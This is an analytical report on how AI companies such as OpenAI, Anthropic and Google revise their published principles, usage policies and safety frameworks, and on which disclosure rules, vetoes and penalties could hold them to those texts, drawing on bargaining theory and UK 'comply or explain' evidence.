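# How AI developers revise their published principles, and what can hold them to what they wrote

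## What AI companies publish about their values, and what it means to be bound

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini) each publish statements of values, rules for customers, plans for handling dangerous models and accounts of how they want their models to act. In this report, "published principles" means any public text in which an AI developer says what it values or what it will or will not do. The companies write these texts themselves, reserve the right to change them, and often do. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

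Anyone who finds a reassuring promise in such a text therefore has to ask whether the company keeps it and whether it will still be there next year. Developers tend to address the second question by offering openness. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change." It is an open question whether such transparency restrains a company or only leaves a record of what its management has decided.

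### Five kinds of text

General principles are the broadest kind. Altman lists five for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. A company uses such principles to explain to staff and the public what it thinks it is doing. They are also useful in politics, and OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda in June with the same list. Google's *AI Principles* have three headings (bold innovation, responsible development, collaboration), and Google publishes a progress report on how it applies them. Principles this broad are hard to break. Google commits to deploying AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", but Google itself judges whether they do, so an outsider would struggle to name a product launch that clearly violated this commitment.

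A usage policy is much more specific. It sets rules for what customers may do with a developer's models, and its main readers are those customers and their lawyers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids using the company's services for weapons development, real-money gambling or political campaigning, among many other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers everyone from a person typing into an app to a business that reaches Claude through a cloud provider, and Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. These are obligations that customers owe to the company. The policy is only partly a promise about whom the company will serve, though the public tends to read it as one. OpenAI may grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions, so a sale that looks forbidden may be consistent with the policy.

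Mission statements and charters set out a company's purpose. Recruits and investors read them, and courts may too where a company's legal form binds its directors to a stated purpose. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its Charter, written in 2018 and still on its website in August 2026, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter leaves the specifics to later agreements, and OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough. Mission statements are shorter than charters, so a few words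 matter more. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. The Charter still includes the aim of building "safe and beneficial AGI".

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for how it will test models for severe dangers and which safeguards each level of danger requires. The longest-running example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company calls "a voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping to produce biological weapons, and explains how it will test for them and what protections it plans to have in place. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has also published dated safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from its deployed models.

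Most readers of safety frameworks are specialists: regulators, safety researchers, rival developers looking for a template, and people who grade the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts assessed nine companies, gave the frameworks poor marks for "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no published framework at all. The institute campaigns on AI risk and picked a panel that takes such risk seriously, so the letter grades are open to dispute, but it is easier to check whether a framework names a decision-maker.

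The last kind is the model behaviour document, which describes how a model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" that the public can read and discuss. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Askell and Carlsmith wrote *Claude's Constitution* with Claude as the "primary audience". The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objected that if Anthropic thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suits the public better.

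Model behaviour documents also differ from the rest because they can be breached without anyone at the company deciding to do so. Selling to a forbidden customer is a decision, but a model can depart from its constitution because training is imprecise. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this and say that Anthropic will be open about the gaps. They also limit the constitution to general-access models; some models Anthropic builds for specialized uses do not fully fit it.

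### Trade-offs, breaches and revisions

All of these texts come under strain when a company would have to give something up to follow them. Here, a trade-off means a decision to put revenue, speed, a contract or political pressure ahead of a stated value. Altman uses the term in a milder sense. He can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", both of which are among its stated values. Anyone with more than one value faces such choices, but the case is harder when a stated value gives way to something the company never listed as a value.

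A company can make some trade-offs without breaking or changing its published principles. Google's promise to weigh benefits against risks is compatible with almost any decision, and so is a policy that allows approved exceptions. When the wording is firm enough to get in the way, a company can breach it by acting against it while it is in force, or revise it first and then act. The contract may be identical either way, but after a revision critics can no longer point to a sentence in force that the act contradicts, and can only argue that the old sentence was better.

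Anthropic's public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 account of four ways the company had fallen short of the letter of the policy's first version. One was a trivial breach, in which the company finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month interval ran out. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in the new version, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed and worse testing. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had itself missed.

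Companies can revise their principles silently or, better, transparently. A silent revision is unannounced, so outsiders find it only by comparing versions. In a transparent revision, the company announces, dates and explains the change, usually keeps earlier versions public, and often adds a redline, a copy that marks every word added or removed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows this practice at its fullest. It archives safety goals that the company has completed or significantly altered. One entry is for a goal to build an in-house method for defeating the safeguards on Anthropic's own models. It gives the goal's wording as of 19 February 2026, the date Anthropic met it (6 October) and the date Anthropic took it off the current list (19 October). Being candid about this goal was easy, because Anthropic had reached it early.

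Many revisions fall somewhere in between. OpenAI has kept a dated changelog for its usage policy since 2021, which is more than many companies do. The entry for 10 January 2024 records an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". It gives the date of the change but not which rules were added or removed, so readers have to compare the versions to find out, just as they would with a silent revision.

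A company's management controls both silent and transparent revision. An enforceable limit is a rule that someone other than management can make the company obey, or can stop it from deleting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), drew this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. That month, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Enforceable limits matter when a company is unwilling to hold back a model itself.

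One half of the definition can hold without the other. Suppose a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own rule but has no say over what the rule is. The company risks a fine if it breaks the rule, but it can delete the rule in the morning and do what it prohibited that afternoon. This arrangement gives some protection, because the regulator can see the change, but much less than it appears to.

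### Four tests

Four questions bring out how far a given text binds the company that wrote it.

1. Who can change the text? It may be the chief executive, the board, or some body that the company does not control. Sometimes the text gives no answer.
2. Who outside management can block the change? A right to hear about a change, or to comment on it, does not count. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body within Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could halt a release independently of the executives, and a body outside the company is a stiffer requirement still.
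3. What happens if the company acts against the text before changing it? The answer may be a lawsuit, a fine, an awkward week in the press, or nothing.
4. How long must pass between announcing a change and acting on it? Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) came out five weeks before the new rules took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days for its own changes that autumn. Such periods let customers adjust. They can also let opponents organise, if the change is one that anybody wants to oppose.

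An invented case shows how the tests apply. A company has promised, "We will not sell to X," and X now offers it a contract worth $500 million a year. In the first version, the promise appears only on a web page. In the second, the company has also published a revision policy, which sets out who may change the text and with what notice. Under this policy, the company will announce any change, post a redline, explain its reasons and wait 30 days. In the third, the company has put the promise into a court-enforceable contract with an independent charity, which must sign any amendment.

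| | Line on a web page (silent revision) | Line with a revision policy (transparent revision) | Contract with a charity (enforceable limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Management | Management | Management and the charity together |
| Who outside can block the change? | Nobody | Nobody | The charity |
| What if the company sells first? | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | Bad publicity, with a dated text to quote | The charity can ask a court to stop the sale |
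| How long before it can act on a change? | No time at all | 30 days, unless management rewrites that rule too | Until the charity agrees, which may be never |

With only the web page, the company can delete the line on a Tuesday and sign with X on the Wednesday. Perhaps a journalist with a saved copy notices in the spring. With the revision policy, everyone knows about the change on the Tuesday. Employees, customers and politicians then have a month to put pressure on management, which may reconsider if the pressure is strong enough. This is a real improvement, but it changes only the last two rows of the table. If management waits out the month, it still gets its $500 million, although the public will know how it did so.

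The charity can stop the sale. But it may lack the money for lawyers or be too friendly with the company, and X may buy through a reseller. This arrangement also has a drawback that the weaker ones avoid, which is that the charity can hold the company to a promise that was a mistake.

### The case for keeping the texts revisable

The best reason to let companies change their published rules is that they wrote the early ones without knowing what the technology would do, and some turned out to be wrong. In February 2021 OpenAI noted in its changelog that it had clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". It also required developers to register their applications until November 2022. Later that month it released ChatGPT, and anyone who wanted a tweet could ask for one. If an outside body had held a veto over changes to the 2021 rules, it would have defended a ban that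 hardly anyone would now want.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for months because it was unsure how the model would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he says the episode taught the company to release systems step by step and learn from each one. Anthropic's first RSP required a safety margin, so tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still have to be scaled up sixfold to reach the danger level. A year later, Anthropic said that nobody there had a technique that could predict such a margin with confidence. Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of Anthropic's constitution to look "deeply wrong in retrospect".

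These examples make a strong case against freezing the texts, but a weaker one for letting management alone revise them. Discussing when a model should follow fixed rules rather than use its judgment, Askell and Carlsmith favour rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. They were writing about Claude, but at least the last two conditions also seem to apply to a company that has a $500 million offer and is deciding whether its old promise still makes sense.

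Altman speaks of "relaxing constraints with more evidence", which is a good standard. But a redline doesn't show whether a rule was dropped because of new evidence or a new customer, and the company explaining the change has an interest in the answer. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi accepts the need for revision but wants to know who approves it. He thinks it is "very obviously too early" to make the constitution difficult to amend, and he also complains that Anthropic has not said who has to approve an amendment.

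## How publicity about a change can restrain a company, and when it cannot

Companies tend to publish promises when keeping them costs little. An AI developer wants to recruit researchers who worry about the technology, reassure cautious customers or persuade legislators that a law can wait, and nobody has yet offered it a contract that would test the promise. By the time someone does, the researchers have joined and the customers have signed. The company already has most of what it wanted from the promise, and keeping it now costs money. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. People have reason to doubt a promise if they can see that it may become expensive to keep.

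### Promises that are wise to make and costly to keep

One way to make a commitment believable is to arrange in advance a penalty for breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying any more than that. The seller can now believe the limit, because a higher price plus the forfeit would exceed what the house is worth to the buyer, and must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller could get around this by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to call off the bet.

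Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling explains that this is a privilege because few people would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they had no way to hold it to its promises. A developer that describes its safety framework as voluntary is mostly declining to make its promises legally enforceable.

Promises can fail even when they are made in good faith. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen to a government that wants the best for everyone and knows exactly what its policies will do. Suppose the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. Once houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build. The government then pays for protection it would rather not have needed, even though it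 made the best choice at each step.

Their two-period version makes the mistake visible. Let S be the social good, π₂ the government's later policy, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

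The best plan, seen from the start, adds one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

A later policy affects earlier behaviour because people act on what they expect the policy to be. Once that behaviour is settled, a government choosing afresh ignores this effect. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its author will have reason to depart from it later. For example, after someone has invented a drug, society would do best to cancel the patent and let everyone make it, but inventors who expected this would invent less. An AI developer that relaxes a rule may likewise be making a reasonable decision at the time while making its next rule less credible.

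The best-known image of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. The political theorist Jon Elster used this image to write about precommitment in 1979, and constitutions seemed a natural example. By his second book on the subject, *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000), he had come to doubt that they were. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Ulysses himself restrained others too, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Similarly, a safety framework can bind the staff who have to run the tests more tightly than the executives who can rewrite it, and if legislators copy it into law, it binds rivals as well.

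In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust: the one who gave the order or the one who later begs them to untie him. The answer is obvious in the story, because Circe had warned them about the Sirens, but much less obvious when a company wants to drop a rule from 2023. The company may be giving in to temptation, or it may have learned that the rule was a mistake. A company that promises only to announce its revisions is at the opposite extreme from the Persian kings described by Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in his book, also titled *Ulysses Unbound*. Their subjects worshipped them as gods, yet the kings could not repeal an established law. Spinoza's source is the sixth chapter of Daniel, where King Darius has to throw Daniel to the lions because he cannot take back his own decree.

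### A small model of the ways out

Some invented numbers help to show what an announcement can do. They are only an illustration, and the unit could be millions of dollars. A company has made a promise and would now gain by abandoning it. It has three ways out:

- It can revise the text silently. There is a 40% chance that someone notices, and the company then loses 60, because hiding a change looks worse than making one. The expected cost is 0.4 × 60 = 24.
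- It can revise the text openly and lose 30 in resignations, lost customers and bad press.
- It can breach the promise while the text is still in force, and lose 80.

The company keeps its promise only if even the least damaging way of abandoning it would lose the company more than it gains. The table shows the result for a modest gain of 27 and a large gain of 100.

| Arrangement | Silent revision | Open revision | Breach | Cheapest way out | Gain of 27 | Gain of 100 |
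|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside rules | 24 | 30 | 80 | 24 | Abandons | Abandons |
| Duty to disclose changes | Closed | 30 | 80 | 30 | Keeps | Abandons |
| Duty to disclose, breach penalty raised | Closed | 30 | 500 | 30 | Keeps | Abandons |
| Outsider can veto revision | Closed | Closed | 80 | 80 | Keeps | Abandons |
| Outsider can veto revision, breach penalty raised | Closed | Closed | 500 | 500 | Keeps | Keeps |

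A duty to disclose, if the company obeys it, adds protection only for the narrow range of promises that the company would gain between 24 and 30 by abandoning. Volunteers who compare versions of documents could achieve the same without any law by raising the chance of discovery from 40% to 50%. The expected loss from a hidden change would then be half of 60, or 30, the same as the loss from announcing it. Better detection beyond that point adds no protection, because the company would announce the change instead.

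Raising the penalty for breach from 80 to 500 also achieves nothing while the company can revise openly for 30. A common complaint about AI laws is that the fines are too small. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The fine is small, but even one a thousand times larger would not protect a promise that the company is free to delete before acting against it.

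The penalty for breach starts to matter when an outsider can veto revisions, because the company can then escape the rule only by breaking it. Without the larger penalty, a veto still fails against a gain of 100, since the company would rather break the rule and lose 80. A veto isn't always necessary. If the company would lose 120 from the public reaction to an open revision and 500 from a breach, the promise would survive a gain of 100 even with management in full control of the text. Silent revision would also have to be impossible, or the company would revise the rule that way and lose only 24.

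A fourth way out is to leave the text alone and reinterpret it. Schelling observed that a negotiator who wants to retreat needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment that even the other side finds persuasive. Vague wording makes such excuses easy to find. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the threat was hard to believe. A company can also find an excuse in how it judges the facts. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP, has said that the old version put great pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he does not think the company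 made unreasonable calls as a result.

The model treats a company as one person weighing gains and losses, but companies are run by many people, and some managers keep promises because they believe in them. The model also leaves out the harm to everyone else when outsiders punish revisions. A company loses the same 30 whether it wants to correct a real mistake or take the money. If outsiders punish every revision, companies will put off corrections and make their next promises vaguer.

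### Who could make open revision expensive

Schelling borrowed from the columnist Walter Lippmann the image of a jewellery store's plate-glass window, which anyone can break easily, but not without an uproar. A revision policy gives a published principle about the same protection. The company can still change the principle easily, but the policy makes the change hard to hide, which protects the principle only if someone looks into the change.

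A company can stake its reputation on a promise only if an audience can see both what it promised and what it did. A redline shows only what it promised. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports that some companies said they had thoroughly attacked their own models to find flaws, but outsiders did not know what they had tested for or what they had found. One expert interviewed for the article complained that the companies' poor transparency made compliance hard to track.

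Employees are the audience closest to the decision, and AI companies need them badly. They can deter a revision only if they hear of it before it is final, agree that it is bad, are hard to replace, and could find work elsewhere. Many also own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason to accept a profitable change.

To leave a company over a dropped promise, customers need a rival that has kept it and an easy way to switch. A business that has built its software around one model will rarely switch because a paragraph in a safety framework has changed. Some customers will welcome a relaxed usage policy because it lets them buy what the company used to refuse to sell.

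Investors could impose the largest costs, because they supply the money for the next model. But they share in the gain from abandoning the promise, so they will object only if they expect a larger loss, perhaps from a lawsuit or a ban. How they would behave is partly guesswork. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a research proposal, started from the premise that investors' role in the race to build AGI was unclear.

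To report on a change, journalists need a dated text, a quick way to compare it with the old one, and readers who care. In May 2024, when companies meeting in Seoul promised to write safety frameworks, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* noted that people gave almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Outsiders have since become more watchful. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, now runs a public dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, and Gallagher's article draws on it. In the model's terms, such monitoring mostly raises the chance of catching a silent revision. It increases the penalty for an open revision only if other people act on what the watchdog finds.

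Only legislators can put the old promise into law. But they are slow, and they need a majority and a clear idea of what the company has removed. The threat of a law is most credible when the company made its promise to avoid one.

All of these groups react more easily to one dramatic change than to ten small ones. Schelling noticed that someone facing a threat can take the forbidden action in small steps, none bad enough to trigger the response. His remedy was to attach a small penalty to each step, so that a man who would kick a dog faces a modest punishment for each pace he takes towards it. Newspapers are not well suited to penalizing small steps. The second company to drop a promise also tends to face a weaker reaction than the first, because unhappy employees and customers have one fewer company to switch to.

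### When disclosure changes conduct

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure rules in many fields. They concluded that disclosure works only if people can use the information in a decision they are already making, and if those who disclose it notice the change in people's choices and have a reason to respond. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles meet both conditions. Diners see the grade in the window while deciding where to eat, and an owner who loses business over a poor grade notices and has a reason to improve. A revised AI safety framework is harder for customers to use in this way, because it usually reaches them as a long document, months after they chose their supplier.

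Jonathan Fox's *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007) is more sceptical. It distinguishes having to answer for one's conduct from facing sanctions for it, and argues that transparency alone does not reliably lead to either. Exposure works through shame, so it has little effect on people who feel none. Fox also calls transparency "opaque" when an institution releases information that does not reveal how it actually behaves. OpenAI's changelog entry of January 2024, which gave the date of a change and described the new rules as clearer, comes close to this.

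A larger body of evidence comes from British corporate governance. Companies listed in the UK must follow a governance code or disclose and explain any departure from it (Flockhart, *Corporate reporting*). This "comply or explain" rule makes departures legal but public, much as transparent revision does. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) examined the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. It checked compliance with eight provisions, such as having a majority of independent outside directors on the audit committee, across 10,288 cases.

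Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period. The biggest rise, from 35% to 80%, was in compliance with the code's recommended limit of one year on directors' notice periods. Long notice periods mean large payoffs for executives who lose their jobs, so these companies gave up something their own directors valued when they could have written a paragraph of explanation instead. Publicity probably contributed to that change. But the study had no comparison group of companies outside the code, and the collapses of Enron and WorldCom halfway through the period increased general interest in governance.

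The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave none in 17% of departures, although the code required one, and that share hardly changed until near the end of the period. For most provisions, only about a fifth of departures came with reasons specific to the company. GlaxoSmithKline gave such a reason in 2002, when it described how its two-year notice periods protected its intellectual property. Rentokil Initial had defended its long contracts in 1998 by saying that the board believed they were in the company's best interests. Companies tended to repeat a poor explanation every year until they complied.

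Shareholders did not seem to mind, since companies that complied earned no significantly higher returns than companies that did not. Among companies that departed from the code, returns differed significantly with the quality of the explanation, and Faure-Grimaud and colleagues concluded that investors were neglecting information they could have profited from. Well-run companies may simply write better explanations. Either way, the investors these explanations were meant for were not reading them very closely. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the journal version of the study, again pointed to problems of monitoring and enforcement.

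The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has pressed for better explanations for years. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021), an unexpectedly high number of companies in one review's sample claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it. A later review, summarised in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, still found boilerplate and unexplained departures. Most recently, FRC (2025) looked at 100 companies and found that the 25 disclosing a departure gave increasingly clear and specific explanations. The FRC champions the flexible approach, so it is a friendly judge of it. Even so, in March 2026, decades after comply or explain began, it published guidance to help investors appreciate a well-reasoned departure (CAalley, *FRC publishes guidance to help investors and advisors*, 2026).

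British companies also do very well on the part of the code that most resembles a list of AI principles, which covers purpose and values. In a 2025 review of 216 large listed companies, Grant Thornton found that 96% clearly stated their purpose and 91% reported a clear set of values. In the energy sector, only 43% of companies complied fully with the whole code.

Comply or explain ought to restrain companies more than transparent revision does. A British company has to explain any departure from a standard that somebody else wrote and that it cannot amend, and its shareholders can vote directors out, whereas an AI developer writes its own standard. Most governance provisions also cost little to follow, so they fall within the narrow range of promises that a little embarrassment can protect. Companies' record of following them is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with billions of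 dollars at stake.

### The forecast that safety policies would not last

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training the most advanced models costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who provide it expect a return and will not accept safety commitments that threaten it. A company founded to make AI safe therefore has to behave like any other profit-maximiser or lose its place among the leaders. Nobody outside the company can force it to keep its framework, and Hermle and Leicht doubted that public pressure would be enough. Meta had no such framework at the time, and its business did not appear to suffer.

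Gallagher thinks events have borne them out, mainly because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment, a promise to stop when safeguards fell short. This is the most telling case, since Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety and so presumably the most to lose. But the word "easily" makes the forecast too strong. If companies always took the cheapest legal way to more money, British directors would have kept their two-year contracts. Companies also build teams and procedures around a policy, and these can outlast the enthusiasm of the people who wrote it.

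Defenders of voluntary frameworks also reply that a promise can be useful even if the company eventually drops it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that early policies such as Anthropic's reduce risk by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if those measures come too late, though it did not consider them a substitute for regulation. If the company later revises the policy openly, outsiders learn which safeguard it found too burdensome, and at roughly what point. Legislators can use that information to decide what a law would have to require. Employees and customers can reconsider their relationship with the company, and researchers can test whether its stated reasons hold up.

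Outsiders can respond to a revision only if they know about it, which is a good reason to revise openly rather than silently. But openness can restrain the company only if the response arrives before the company has done whatever the old rule forbade. Rivals also learn from what happens. If the first company to drop a promise loses a few employees and gets a week of bad headlines, the others know roughly what to expect if they do the same.

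## Who may rewrite each document, and on what notice

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises the public any advance notice before it changes a safety framework. In 2026, both gave customers about a month's notice or more of changes to their usage policies, so advance notice is evidently feasible. Without it, outsiders have to rely on someone inside the company to object for them.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the old one. These rules come from version 3.4, which took effect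 in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers the dangers that the company considers most severe. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but a revision does not need its approval first. According to OpenAI (2025), a committee of the board can also delay a model's release until the company has resolved safety concerns. This power does not extend to the framework's wording, which management decides.

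The newer one, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to it. The company presents material updates to the board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but doesn't specify whether either group could reject them. It promises to publish its reasons for these updates, but can do so up to 30 days afterwards.

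The table shows what each company has bound itself to do, which is often less than it does in practice.

| Framework | Who approves a change | Who must be consulted | Can anyone outside management refuse? | Advance notice | Published reasons | Redline | Earlier versions kept | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Board | LTBT | Yes, the board | None required | Not stated (must log differences) | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
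| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group, normally | The board can reverse a decision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Not stated | Board committee and Irish directors see material updates | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, within 30 days after a material update | Not stated | Not stated | No |

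Anthropic only has to keep the current version of its policy online, but it keeps all of them and usually explains what it changed. In May 2026 it linked to a redline for each of the three small updates that spring, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite that preceded them. A redline of a complete rewrite may be hard to read, but the larger the change, the more readers depend on the company's own summary. Anthropic could stop keeping old versions, explaining changes and providing redlines without breaking its policy.

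Some other developers are less clear about who is in charge. The Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to make clear who has authority to decide, and Meta to have its framework audited. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the institute found no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A veto over changes to those thresholds would achieve little, since crossing one has no set consequence.

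### One change, step by step

Anthropic's procedure has the most safeguards of the three, because the board has to agree before a change takes effect. Version 3.4, for example, changed who can see the full text of Anthropic's Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, which it publishes with redactions. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy. It now promises one to at least 200 employees and a copy with minimal redactions to the rest. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. The change matters because Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out too much.

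The policy takes such a change through these steps:

1. The chief executive and the RSO propose it. The wording suggests that both must agree, so the RSO could stop the change here, though only by defying the chief executive.
2. Colleagues may comment. Anthropic requires internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not on amendments to the policy. Employees can report violations anonymously, but proposing a new rule does not violate the old one. An objector can argue at this stage but has no formal way to delay the change.
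3. The board consults the LTBT. The trustees can ask for more time, but Anthropic sets no minimum period for the consultation, and they cannot refuse the change.
4. The board decides. If the directors refuse, the old rule stays.
5. Anthropic publishes the new version, perhaps on the day it takes effect. By the time outsiders can object, the rule may already have changed.
6. Anthropic records the differences in its changelog. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

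Outsiders can still press for another revision. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed to two unclear passages, and Anthropic rewrote both within six weeks. But Anthropic described these edits as clarifications, so they are weak evidence that critics could get a deleted rule restored.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could report that the company had skipped the board's approval, but would not judge whether the directors were right to approve something.

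### When a rival's conduct relaxes the rule

A company may not need to revise a rule that already contains an exception. One such exception, a competitor clause, lets a developer relax its rule if rivals do not follow a similar one. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

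There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, attackers will use it. OpenAI's strict filters then prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users.

But the clause sets a low minimum. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 10%. OpenAI could go down to 20% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and the worse the rival's model is, the easier it is to conclude that a second lax model adds little risk.

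If OpenAI made such an adjustment, the rule requiring safeguards would read exactly as before, and a watchdog comparing versions would find no difference. The public would depend on OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment, and the company has set no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has no separate duty to acknowledge an adjustment in that assessment.

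The clause appears to have still been in place on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 framework in announcing that the company's Astra model had reached the highest danger level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last in its present form.

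Anthropic's version instead requires delay, but only in two competitive situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

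Neither duty applies if the race is close and some competitors are careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It can still choose to pause in other cases, as it did when it held back new models in 2026.

Anthropic has one safeguard here that OpenAI lacks. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report. The trustees can refuse, but only if someone acknowledges how much the comparison mattered. Their veto also depends on the policy, which the board can amend after consulting them, without their approval.

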